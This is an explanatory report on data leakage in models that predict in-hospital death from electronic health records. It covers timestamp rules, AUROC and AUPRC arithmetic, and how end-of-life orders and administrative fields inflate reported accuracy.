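# Data leakage in models that predict death from electronic health records

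## What does a death-prediction model see, and what does its AUROC measure?

A mortality prediction model uses a patient's electronic health record (EHR) to estimate how likely the patient is to die, usually before leaving the hospital. The EHR is the hospital's digital record of orders, drugs, test results, vital signs, notes and billing codes. Ward staff can use the estimate to decide which patients a senior doctor should see first. Researchers build these models from the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. They mostly report a model's accuracy as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Values above 0.90 are common.

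Some of that accuracy can be spurious. The complete record of a patient who died includes what staff wrote once they expected the death and what they filed after it. A model with access to those entries will do better in a study than it could at the bedside. This is called leakage, and understanding how it happens requires knowing what is in the record and when each entry was added.

### One stay in the record

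In a hypothetical example, a 74-year-old woman comes to the emergency department with pneumonia and dies on her sixth day in the hospital. Hour 0 is her arrival.

| Hour it happened | Entry | Hour staff could first read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrival; diagnoses from earlier visits | 0 |
| 1 | Heart rate 118, low blood oxygen | 1.7 |
| 2 | Doctor orders an antibiotic | 2 |
| 3 | Nurse gives the antibiotic | 3 |
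| 30 | Transfer to intensive care | 30 |
| 40 | Nurse draws blood for a laboratory test | 48 |
| 100 | DNR order ("do not resuscitate" if heart or breathing stops) | 100 |
| 122 | Order for comfort care (relief of symptoms, after a decision to stop trying to prolong life) | 122 |
| 130 | Death | 130 |
| no time of their own | ICD codes, the standard diagnosis codes used for billing | about 300 |

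The patient's heart rate is a measurement of her body. The antibiotic order, the DNR order and the comfort care order result from clinicians' decisions, and such entries are called clinician-initiated data. The last two also show that staff had come to expect her death.

Older prediction models used little of this. Researchers picked a few variables by hand, a median of 27 according to a review cited in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues, 2018). That study, led from Google, covered 216,221 hospital stays at two US academic medical centers and turned each patient's whole record into a sequence of tokens in chronological order. A token here is one data element at one moment, such as the name of a drug. The antibiotic order in the table would give several tokens (trade name, generic name, ingredients), and a doctor's note gives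 one for every word. The sequence starts with the patient's first recorded visit, often years earlier, so the average patient had 137,882 tokens at admission and 216,744 by discharge. A neural network then learned which tokens and combinations of tokens were associated with death. This meant nobody had to choose the variables, but also that nobody could check by hand whether every token belonged in the input.

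Current models treat a patient's record as a sequence of tokens, much as language models treat text. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next token in records from a Toronto children's hospital. They then used what it had learned for 74 prediction tasks, including in-hospital death. A blood glucose value, for example, becomes a token for "glucose, third tenth of the range". In one version of their data, a laboratory test leaves a single token at the time of the final result. In another, it leaves three tokens, for the order, the collection of the sample and the result, each at its own time. With three tokens, the model can use the fact that a doctor ordered the test before the result is known.

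Such a model can also produce a risk estimate by continuing the record. *Autoregressive EHR Foundation Models with Multimodal Inputs* (2026) describes one that starts from the patient's record up to the moment of admission to intensive care and generates token after token until it reaches either a death or a discharge from the unit. It does this 20 times. If 7 of the 20 runs for the woman with pneumonia ended in death, her score would be 0.35. (Runs that reach 4,096 tokens without either ending drop out of the count.)

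### Prediction time, and the two times of a record

Whatever network they use, researchers must choose the prediction time, which is the moment when the model issues its estimate. For the woman in the table, we set it at hour 44. The observation window is the part of the record the model may read, here everything up to hour 44. Some studies leave a gap between the end of that window and the first death that counts. With a 12-hour gap, predicting a death at hour 50 would not count as correct, because the warning would have come too late for anyone to do much with it. The lead time is the time from the prediction to the death, which is 130 − 44 = 86 hours for the woman in the table.

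Even with a fixed prediction time, the time from prediction to death varies widely. Guo and colleagues made predictions at midnight on the day of admission and included any death from then until discharge, so a death the next morning and a death three weeks later count equally in the result.

The nurse drew the blood sample at hour 40, before the prediction at hour 44, but the laboratory didn't report the result until hour 48. Hour 40 is the event time, when something happened to the patient, and hour 48 is the availability time (also called storage time), when anyone could first read the record of it. A researcher who sorts the data by event time and keeps everything up to hour 44 will give the model a result that no doctor on the ward had yet seen.

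The mistake is easy to make because many databases file a result under its event time. MIMIC, a public set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital that thousands of studies have used, keeps two times for each laboratory result: the event time, which is usually when the specimen was taken, and the time the value became available. According to the documentation of MIMIC's *labevents* table, the event time is as a rule "significantly earlier". The normal turnaround given for the older version of the data is 4 to 12 hours, so the eight hours in the example are normal. Vital signs can lag too. In an example from MIMIC's guide to its time columns, a nurse charts a heart rate at 04:00 and validates it at 04:40.

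The rule that follows is short. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EHR2Trace*, a system for converting hospital records into data for models, put a double condition on every timed event. With $E$ for its event time, $A$ for its availability time and $T$ for the prediction time, the condition is:

$$E \le T, \qquad A \le T$$

A record may go into the model only if its event time and its entry time are both at or before the prediction time. The entry time is usually the later of the two, so it usually determines whether the record is allowed. The event time matters in the rare case where the entry comes first, as when a nurse assesses a patient's consciousness at 03:50 and charts the score for 04:00. At 03:55 the score is readable, but the rule still excludes it. This delays the score by five minutes, which is a safer error than admitting a record too early.

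Yang and colleagues describe a real MIMIC patient whose case closely matches the invented one. A sample to test thyroid-stimulating hormone and vitamin B12 was drawn at hour 40.10, the prediction was made at hour 44.08, and the results became available at hour 48.07. Their system withholds both results. In a second patient, the result of a lung washing became available 61 days after the procedure. Across the MIMIC demonstration data, availability came later than the event for 71% of timed events. The rule depends on the recorded times, however. When the availability time is missing, the system uses the event time and flags the entry as an assumption, so the researcher must decide whether to trust it.

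*Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how data reach a model: staff and devices fill the hospital's databases, engineers copy these into simplified tables, and researchers turn the tables into inputs. A live system at the bedside runs the same steps but needs no rule to exclude later data, because at hour 44 the database does not yet contain the result from hour 48. In a retrospective study, the whole stay has already been recorded, so the researcher has to work out which data were not yet available at hour 44.

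### AUROC and AUPRC by hand

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. For a few patients, one can work it out by counting pairs.

Suppose a model is tested on six patients. The two who died had scores of 0.62 and 0.20, and the four survivors had 0.41, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes eight pairs. The score of 0.62 is higher than all four survivors' scores, and 0.20 is higher than all of them except 0.41. The patient who died therefore has the higher score in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. (A tie would count as half.) The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.875, even though every patient's predicted risk would be half as high.

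AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who go on to die, and recall is the share of all deaths that are flagged. *Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of such measures, describes the area as the average precision over all levels of recall. In the six-patient example, lowering the threshold until it catches the first death flags one patient, who died, so precision is 1. Lowering it to 0.20 flags three patients, two of whom died, so precision is 2/3. The average of the two precisions is 0.83.

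Death is rarer than this in a general hospital. In the data of Rajkomar and colleagues, 2.3% of stays ended in death. If we keep the two deaths but replace each survivor with 20 survivors who have the same score, we get 82 patients and a death rate of 2.4%. Of the 160 pairs, 140 are in the right order, so the AUROC is still 0.875. But the precision at the second death falls from 2/3 to 2/22, because 20 survivors now rank above her, and the AUPRC drops to 0.55.

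McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that show where the two part ways. Let $t$ run over the scores of the patients who died, and let FPR($t$), the false positive rate, be the share of survivors who score at least $t$. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{survival}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} \ge t)}\right]$$

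The AUROC formula does not include the death rate. The AUPRC formula divides the false positive rate by the share of all patients the model would flag. When deaths are rare and the model is good, that share is small, so each false positive counts more.

In the 2018 study, the model had an AUROC of 0.95 at one of the two hospitals a day after admission. With the threshold set to catch 80% of deaths, staff would have had to examine 7.4 patients for each death found. The test data from that hospital held 9,624 stays and 170 deaths, so catching 136 of the deaths means flagging about 1,000 patients, some 870 of whom survive. The AUROC can still be so high because those 870 are only 9% of all survivors. With the older warning score used for comparison, which had an AUROC of 0.85, staff would have had to examine 14.3 patients for each death found.

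McDermott and colleagues dispute the conclusion of many papers that AUPRC is the better measure when the outcome is rare, and their argument is sound. A lower score is not in itself a more accurate measure of performance. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC about equal to the death rate, so an AUPRC of 0.55 where 2.4% of patients die is no worse a performance than 0.83 where 33% die. Correcting the order of two misranked neighboring patients raises the AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a team with time to see only the highest-scoring patients. It also favors improvements in groups of patients with higher death rates, which may be unfair to the rest. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) likewise attributes the gap between the two numbers to their measuring different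 things, and rejects the idea that AUROC overestimates performance.

Neither AUROC nor AUPRC can detect leakage. Suppose the score of 0.20 belongs to the woman with pneumonia at hour 44, and an error in preparing the data also gives the model her comfort care order from hour 122. Her score rises to 0.90, every pair is now in the right order, and both measures equal 1. They are calculated only from scores and outcomes, so they don't take into account when the information became available.

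### What leakage means

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2012) is an early formal account of the problem, written after leakage had affected several public prediction contests. It defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target (here, death) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". This definition is hard to apply mainly because what is legitimate depends on what the model is for.

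*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. This relationship does not hold in the cases the researchers want to make claims about, so the reported accuracy is usually too high. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and regard that as a lower bound. By May 2024, the running list at Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

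Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. That information would not exist for a new, undiagnosed patient, and if it did, there would be nothing left to predict. Both problems also arise in predicting hospital deaths, so a working definition has to cover both. Leakage is the use, in training or testing, of information about the outcome that would be unavailable or of no use when the model makes its prediction in practice. The ICD codes in the last row of the table would be unavailable because, as *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out, hospitals finalize them only after discharge. As an example of information that is available but of no use, Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, imagine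 a model that learns to predict death whenever someone has switched off the ventilator within the past hour. The entry is in the record in time and the prediction is nearly always right, but it helps nobody. Many features fall between that case and an ordinary warning sign, and whether they count as leakage is disputed. Kapoor and Narayanan do not try to settle which features are legitimate, because they think that requires knowledge of the particular field.

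All of these leaks come through features, the inputs that describe a patient. Leakage can also come through shared patients. If one of the woman's earlier stays is in the training data and her last is in the test data, the model may do well on her partly because it was trained on her earlier records. This also inflates results, and keeping all of a patient's stays on one side of the split prevents it. But a study that does this perfectly can still include the comfort care order from hour 122 in its model's inputs.

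## How does an approaching death show up in the record before it happens?

Hospital staff expect most of the deaths that happen there. According to *Quality of dying in hospital general wards*, nurses had highly expected 54% of 187 deaths on general wards and moderately expected another 34%. The nurses gave these judgments after the patients had died, so hindsight may have raised the numbers. Staff who expect a death write orders, stop some treatments and start others, and talk to the family, and nearly all of this leaves entries in the record. A model can then predict the death from these entries without having learned much about the illness.

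### Orders

The clearest sign of an approaching death in the record is the code status order, which sets out what staff should do if the patient's heart or breathing stops. *Reversals and limitations on high-intensity, life-sustaining treatments* (Chavez, Richman and colleagues, 2018) describes the system at Stanford's hospital. An attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, signs one of four orders. Full Code is the default and sets no limits. Partial Code excludes particular measures, such as a breathing tube. The other two are DNR (do not resuscitate) and Comfort Care. After a Comfort Care order, staff stop any life support that conflicts with it.

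A comfort care order is associated with death because a senior doctor who knows the case has judged that the patient will probably die soon, and because the order ends the treatment that was keeping the patient alive. Chavez and colleagues followed 10,157 patients who were on life support and started as Full Code. Of the 770 who moved to Comfort Care, 714 (93%) died in the hospital. Those 714 made up half of all deaths in the group, and 82% of the patients who died had some limit on resuscitation.

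A DNR order by itself is a weaker sign, because it leaves all other treatment in place. Saha, Moreno and colleagues (2016), in *Outcomes of Patients Who Have Do Not Resuscitate Status*, counted 686 patients who already had DNR status when they arrived at a Miami Beach hospital, 2.2% of admissions over eighteen months. Of these patients, 36% died in the hospital, compared with 1.5% of everyone else. Most of the DNR patients left alive, but the group still accounted for about a third of the hospital's deaths.

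Orders that doctors write during a stay in intensive care are a stronger sign of approaching death. In *Practice and Predictors of Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders*, Asiri, Alenezi and colleagues (2024) studied a unit in Riyadh that admits nobody with an existing DNR order and requires three physicians to agree on a new one. Of 24,790 patients, 13% received an order, typically three days after admission. Among patients with an order, 82% died in the hospital, compared with 18% of those without one.

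Evidence from pneumonia patients suggests that a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order gives a model information it would not get from the patient's measurements, even though doctors look at those too. *Do-not-resuscitate orders in patients with community-acquired pneumonia* reports that 62% of patients with a DNR order died within 30 days, against 4% of those without. Among patients with a low score on a standard severity scale, the order was associated with a 32-fold higher hazard of death, though this estimate is very imprecise (confidence interval 8.5 to 123). Among the sickest patients, the hazard was 9-fold higher. Both estimates were adjusted for age, other diseases and several further factors. Doctors and families evidently knew something about these patients that the severity score left out.

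How long before death a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order enters the record depends on the ward. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) measured the time from DNR decision to death in intensive care at the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC. The median was 8 hours for White patients, 10 for Black patients and 11.5 for patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "other". In *The do-not-resuscitate order for terminal cancer patients in mainland China*, the median was one day, and 41% of the orders were dated the day of death. The interval is longer on ordinary wards. *Current End-of-Life Care Needs and Care Practices in Acute Care Hospitals* covers 1,018 deaths, 87.5% of them with a DNR order, at a median of seven days before death. If a model's input ends a day before death, it would therefore exclude most of the Boston orders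 but include most of the ward orders.

Signs of an approaching death also tend to appear in the record in sequence. *What care do people with dementia receive at the end of life?*, an audit of people with dementia, found that resuscitation plans appeared a median of six days before a hospital death, comfort assessment charts three days before and end-of-life pathways two days before.

A request for a palliative care consultation usually comes earlier still. The ward doctor or oncologist makes the request, and the specialists then help with symptoms and with decisions about further treatment. In *Trends in specialized palliative care referrals at an oncology center*, the median time from referral to death was 25 days. Of the 115 children with a DNR order in *Timing of Do-Not-Resuscitate Order Establishment Varies by Illness Trajectory and Clinical Context*, 95 received the order on or after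 the day of their first palliative consultation, and only 6 received it before. A consultation in the record can therefore signal a DNR order before anyone has written it. But many patients die without a consultation. In the Boston study, only 28% of the patients who died had one.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) reports that about 1.2% of patients in MIMIC receive a new do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order within the next 24 hours, and 1.9% within 48. The paper treats a new DNR order as an outcome worth predicting in its own right, on the grounds that it shows how close a patient is to a crisis. Other researchers use the same order as a model input.

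### Treatments that stop and drugs that start

The ventilator rule from the review by Ghassemi and colleagues predicts death if someone has switched off the machine in the past hour. It detects cases in which a family and the doctors have agreed to end life support. Staff then either reduce the ventilator's help step by step, often leaving the breathing tube in place, or stop the machine and take the tube out. *Intensive care clinicians' experiences of palliative withdrawal of mechanical ventilation* calls the first method terminal weaning and the second terminal extubation. The ventilator sends its settings to the record, in some hospitals every minute, so the change appears there almost at once.

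Death often comes soon after life support is withdrawn. Among 616 patients at several centers in *Machine learning determination of motivators of terminal extubation*, the median time to death was about an hour, whether or not the breathing tube was removed. The 140 patients in *Prediction of survival time after terminal extubation* had a similar median of 47 minutes, but a quarter of them lived for more than a day, and one lived for almost 17 days.

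Ghassemi and colleagues set up the task with all data up to the time of death. When every record runs to its end, a ventilator that stopped in the final hour means death in nearly every case, because patients who recover come off the ventilator days before going home. At a fixed prediction time early in the stay, the same event would be ambiguous, and the model would need other entries to interpret it. Most people who come off a ventilator are getting better. At Stanford, 7,932 of the patients on life support used a ventilator at some point, and only 1,423 patients in the whole group died. Albu and colleagues object that, so close to the event, a strong feature detects an outcome the staff already know about and does not predict it.

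Hospitals also differ greatly in how often they withdraw treatment. Asiri and colleagues cite a review of 56 studies that found withdrawal before 42% of intensive care deaths on average, with a range from 0 to 84%. In the Brazilian unit described in *Mechanical ventilation withdrawal as a palliative procedure*, 282 patients on ventilators had some limit on their treatment, and staff withdrew the ventilator from only 31. A model that had come to rely on this signal in a hospital where withdrawal is routine would lose much of it in the Brazilian unit.

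Drugs are a less direct sign of approaching death. Many hospitals have a comfort care order set, a bundle of orders that a doctor can sign in one step, and it often includes a continuous morphine infusion. The palliative care specialists in *The meaning of comfort measures only order sets* complained that colleagues start the infusion by reflex. One recalled a request to put a woman on morphine while she was happily watching television, because "well, she's comfort care now." According to *End-of-Life and Palliative Care in a Critical Care Setting*, 60% of intensive care patients near the end of life receive morphine, and between 45% and 82% receive benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

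*Aggressiveness of care in the last days of life*, a study of a Korean emergency department, used opioid treatment in the last 24 hours of life as its index of comfort care. A neural network can make the same inference, with the same errors, because patients also receive opioids for pain after surgery.

Routine blood tests, by contrast, can indicate an approaching death when they stop. Hospitals commonly take blood early each morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. Once the aim is comfort, a daily sodium level has no purpose, so the doctor can stop ordering it and the values in the record end. This signal is limited because many patients are still tested close to death. In the dementia audit, 48% of the patients who died in the hospital had some investigation in their final 72 hours. *The effect of a palliative care pathway on medical interventions* reports that the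 median number of laboratory tests in the last 90 days of life fell only from 9.5 to 8 after a hospital introduced a formal pathway.

Extra tests can signal an approaching death as much as missing tests can. A blood count taken at three in the morning usually means that someone was worried about the patient. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to survive three years than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour of a test order sometimes predicts death better than the test result does.

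Researchers often fill in missing test values with estimates, a step called imputation, but this only partly hides the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses a separate network to fill in the values, and acknowledges that the prediction model can still recover some information about which tests staff had actually done.

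### Notes

Doctors, nurses and social workers use notes to record information that order forms have no field for, mainly what was said in family meetings. Chavez and colleagues wanted to know why patients changed course, but their structured data contained no record of these conversations. A doctor might write that a patient's daughter will accept comfort care if her mother is no better by tomorrow, and the comfort care order might follow a day later. If a researcher removes every order from the inputs but keeps the notes, the model still receives the same information, and receives it earlier.

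The notes also repeat information from the orders. For *Code Status Transitions of Patients with Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, two researchers searched MIMIC-IV records for terms such as "DNR" and "full code" to find out when patients' status had changed. In *Validity of ICD codes to identify do-not-resuscitate orders among older adults*, Callahan, Acharya and Hollenbeak (2023) searched the notes of 5,016 heart failure patients over 65 and found a DNR order for 1,498 of them. The billing codes for the same stays captured 85% of those orders. Most of these decisions were therefore recorded twice, by different people for different purposes.

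### Administrative fields

Clerks, billing staff and the hospital's software produce the remaining entries, which are not meant as judgments about the patient's chances. Total length of stay is the easiest to overlook. The software calculates it by subtracting the time of admission from the time of discharge, which for a patient who dies is the time of death or soon after, so the value does not exist until the stay is over. A research table may still list it in the same row as age and sex, as if it were known from the start.

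Length of stay alone predicts death poorly. In the Boston data, the median was 8 days for patients who died and 6 for those who survived. But length of stay can reveal much more about the outcome when combined with the rest of the record. The woman with pneumonia stayed for 130 hours in total, so a model given this number at hour 44 can infer that her stay will end 86 hours later. A 74-year-old who has just reached intensive care with severe pneumonia seldom goes home in three and a half days, so death is the more likely outcome.

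Other fields reveal the outcome more directly, such as a discharge destination of "hospice" or discharge diagnosis codes that coders assign after the stay. Appointment dates can also reveal it. At the cancer center, 117 patients had a first palliative visit scheduled for a date after their death.

Hospital bills record much of a patient's care, because almost every test, drug and bed produces a charge. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained a neural network on 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. It used the patient's demographic details, facts about the hospital and doctor, and charges from the calendar day of admission, but no vital signs or test results. Its AUROC for death in the hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the best result in the 2018 Google study, which used the full record. The comparison is loose, because the hospitals differ and some patients arrived so close to midnight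 that they had almost no first-day charges. It still shows how well a model can predict death from what clinicians do, without any measurement of the patient's body. However, most first-day charges reflect ordinary diagnosis and treatment, so the 0.89 can't tell us how much of the accuracy comes from staff who already expect a death.

### How much one flag adds to the AUROC

To calculate the effect of a single entry of this kind, suppose it flags a share $s$ of the patients who die and a share $f$ of the survivors. Suppose also that the model ranks every flagged patient above every unflagged one and orders the patients within each group by its other features, which have an AUROC of $a$ in both groups.

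Pairing a random patient who died with a random survivor leaves three cases:

- The patient who died has the flag and the survivor does not. This happens with probability $s(1-f)$, and the order is always right.
- The survivor has the flag and the patient who died does not. This happens with probability $(1-s)f$, and the order is always wrong.
- Both have the flag, or neither does. This happens with probability $sf + (1-s)(1-f)$, and the order is right with probability $a$.

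Adding up the correct pairs gives

$$\text{AUROC} = s(1-f) + a\,[\,sf + (1-s)(1-f)\,]$$

A study at a hospital in Ghent, Belgium, gives realistic values of $s = 0.31$ and $f = 0.007$. With $a = 0.85$, the first term is 0.308 and the second is 0.85 × 0.687 = 0.584, so the AUROC is about 0.89.

If $f$ stays at 0.007, a flag on 10% of deaths gives 0.86, a flag on half of them gives 0.92, and a flag on 90% gives 0.98. The clinical studies allow the same calculation with real orders:

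| Patients and flag | $s$ | $f$ | AUROC if $a$ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All admissions, Miami Beach: DNR status on arrival (Saha and colleagues) | 0.35 | 0.014 | 0.89 |
| Intensive care, Riyadh: DNR order during the stay (Asiri and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.031 | 0.89 |
| Life support, Stanford: comfort care (Chavez and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.006 | 0.92 |
| Intensive care, Boston: comfort care (Siddiqui and colleagues) | 0.70 | about 0.02 | 0.95 |
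| Life support, Stanford: any limit on resuscitation (Chavez and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.058 | 0.96 |

The figure for the Boston survivors is approximate because the published counts do not add up. The Riyadh order flags more of the deaths than the Miami Beach one but yields the same AUROC, because it also flags more of the survivors, and each flagged survivor ranks above every unflagged patient who dies. The Miami Beach flag exists from the first hour of the stay, but the Stanford and Boston figures count orders up to the moment of death, so they apply only to a model whose observation window runs that far.

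The flag accounts for only part of the rise in AUROC from 0.85 to 0.89. It would account for all of it if the other features alone reached 0.85 among all patients. But flagged patients usually look sicker on other measures too, so those features alone would already rank many of them near the top and reach an AUROC above 0.85 among all patients.

The gain in the average comes only from patients who die with the flag. With the Ghent values, such a patient outranks a random survivor with probability 0.999. For a patient who dies without the flag, the probability is 0.844, slightly below the 0.85 expected if the flag did not exist, because a few flagged survivors now rank higher. In a hospital with 10,000 stays and 200 deaths, the top of the list would hold 62 patients who die and 69 who survive, and someone has already made a decision about each of them. The other 138 patients who die, for whom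 a warning could be new information, are about as hard to find as before.

### Why models that read the whole record are more exposed

Older severity scores for intensive care, such as APACHE and SAPS, rely mainly on a short list of hand-picked measurements, including temperature, blood pressure, pulse, creatinine and a coma scale. A reader can check the list for a DNR order in a minute. Leakage is still possible, since sedation lowers the coma score whatever the reason for it, including comfort care for a dying patient. But there are few enough possible routes for a reader to consider each one.

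Developers of short scores can also test them without patients on comfort measures only. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) did this, and on patients from hospitals outside the training data, the new scores still had a higher AUROC than the older ones, apart from two versions of APACHE. Finding the patients to exclude took some knowledge of the databases. MIMIC-III records their status in the table of bedside charting, while eICU, a public database of intensive care stays from many US hospitals, records it in a table of care plans.

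Nobody can go through the inputs of a deep model like Google's in this way. Deleting the obvious entries is of limited help, because several weak traces together can replace a strong one. Suppose a researcher removes all comfort care orders, but three traces remain: a morphine infusion, an end to the morning blood tests, and a phrase in the nursing notes. If each occurs independently in 60% of patients with a comfort care order and in 5% of the rest, then any one trace is only 12 times as common among patients with the order. But at least two of the three occur in 65% of patients with the order and in 0.7% of the rest, which is about 90 times as common. Real traces are not independent, as sedated patients on a ventilator show, so the true gain from combining three would be smaller, but a deep model has far more than three to combine.

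Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, examined a model of this kind with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into separate features that a person can try to interpret. In the first layer, nearly half of the features responded to a single type of token. By the seventh, the average feature responded to about 30 types. One feature in the MIMIC-IV version combined benzodiazepines, opioids and the anesthetic propofol, which the researchers interpret as the sedation of patients on ventilators. The network had therefore merged separate drug entries into one signal, but nothing shows that it used this signal to recognize dying patients. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, only 21% of the features reappeared.

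The same study compared predictions from the first 48 hours with predictions from the entire stay, including any comfort care orders and withdrawal of treatment at the end. On the eICU data, using the entire stay raised the AUROC from 0.827 to 0.855 for a simple count of tokens, and from 0.871 to 0.998 for the sparse features from the network. Some of that rise is legitimate, because a longer record also contains more measurements of the patient. The simple count improved more on MIMIC-IV, from 0.864 to 0.945, so simple models can also benefit from the end of the record.

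## When is such a feature a leak and when is it a fair predictor?

The woman with pneumonia has a DNR order from hour 100 and dies at hour 130. A model that predicts at hour 101 can use the order without leakage, because the order's event time and availability time both fall before the prediction time. The prediction will probably be right, but it may add little for a doctor who signed the order an hour earlier.

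### Two views of the same order

On the strict view, this is not leakage, because the model may use anything that staff could read at the prediction time and nothing recorded later. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a 2026 study of a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, applies this view. Its prediction time is discharge from the hospital, so it includes ventilator use during the stay as an input and excludes everything from follow-up visits. That suits its purpose, which is to plan rehabilitation, and the paper warns against using the model at admission. The strict view is also easy to enforce, since a program can compare timestamps without medical knowledge.

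On the use-based view, a feature also leaks if it makes the prediction pointless for its purpose. For example, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might use as an input the antibiotics a doctor has started for sepsis. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* treats these antibiotics as a leak in the strict sense, because the doctor starts them after the moment when the model is meant to be used. On the use-based view, they would be a leak even if the doctor had started them earlier, because a doctor who has started them already suspects sepsis.

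The two views lead to different judgments of the high blood pressure model mentioned earlier, which predicted new cases within the next year with an AUROC of 0.870. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) pointed out in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* that five of the model's six most important inputs were common drugs for high blood pressure. The prescriptions came before the prediction, so using them broke no rule about timing. But the critics were concerned that the model might be finding patients who already had the condition but had no recorded diagnosis. They accept that this would do well in a prediction competition, but a doctor can infer high blood pressure from the prescription alone. The drugs' contribution to the 0.870 is unknown because the critics could only ask for the AUROC to be recalculated without them.

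A few ICD codes, such as the one for brain death, are leaks for two reasons. They are assigned too late to use in a prediction, and, as *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out, they describe events almost equivalent to the outcome. A warning based on brain death would be useless even if the hospital assigned the code within minutes.

Considering how a model will be used can also show that a feature is fair. According to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 review, many models diagnose kidney disease from the same laboratory values that define it. That is acceptable for automatically sorting patients by their present condition, but high accuracy at this task doesn't show that a model can predict the disease early. *Do no harm*, by Wiens, Saria and colleagues, makes a similar point about models that predict death. Such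 a model can reach a high AUROC by learning patterns of end-of-life care, so its usefulness has to be judged against the situation in which staff will use it.

### Why the "no time machine" rule is not enough

In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue that avoiding leakage takes more nuance than the strict, often-taught "no time machine" rule, which bars a model from using information from its own future. They propose judging leakage by the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions. They describe some leakage as appropriate and some as inappropriate, so they treat it as a tradeoff to weigh and not always an error. Their appropriate leakage is what this report calls a fair predictor.

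The three words, taken in their ordinary sense, each raise a question about the woman's DNR order.

Cadence is when and how often the model issues a prediction. A model that runs once, at hour 44, makes its prediction before the do-not-resuscitate order is written. A model that runs every hour from hour 1 to hour 129 makes 129 predictions for this patient, and the last 30 can use the order. All 30 obey the time rule. If a study pools every hourly prediction into one AUROC, nearly a quarter of the predictions this patient contributes were made after the doctors had agreed not to resuscitate her.

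Perspective concerns whether the prediction is made during the hospital stay or after it. A ward doctor makes predictions during the stay and can't know the discharge codes. For an analyst who compares hospitals using finished stays, the codes are ordinary data. If the rule ignores this difference, it is too lax for the doctor, because it allows the DNR order as a predictor, and too strict for the analyst.

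Applicability concerns the patients whose scores someone will act on. An alarm that calls a rescue team is of little use to a patient on comfort care. If the test data include such patients, predicting their deaths correctly raises the model's measured performance, even though the team would never have tried to prevent those deaths.

### The timing of laboratory tests

A DNR order is an easy case because its meaning is plain. A blood test is harder because both the result and the decision to order the test carry information. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how much information the decision carries in *Biases in electronic health record data*. The earlier remark about blood counts taken at unusual hours comes from this study.

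They studied all 669,452 eligible patients seen at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005 to July 2006, and 272 types of laboratory test. For each patient and type of test, they picked one result at random from that year, along with the previous test of the same type if there was one. This gave 8.9 million observations. The outcome was whether the record listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

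In the first experiment, the models used only the patient's age, sex and race and whether the patient had had a given test. The presence of a test order was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, patients who had the test were less likely to die. These included cholesterol tests and others that doctors typically order at routine checkups, so the patients who have them are generally well enough to go for a checkup.

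The second experiment compared how well a test's result and its timing worked as predictors. One model received the value of the result and any flag marking it as high or low. Another received the hour of the day, the day of the week and the history of earlier tests, including the interval since the last one. For 174 of the 210 types of test with enough consecutive pairs to compare, at least one of the two kinds of information improved on predictions from age, sex and race. Timing predicted better than the result for 118 of those 174 (68%), but it rarely made the result unnecessary, since the best model used both for 127 tests.

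The white blood cell count shows what lies behind these numbers:

| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, tested at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
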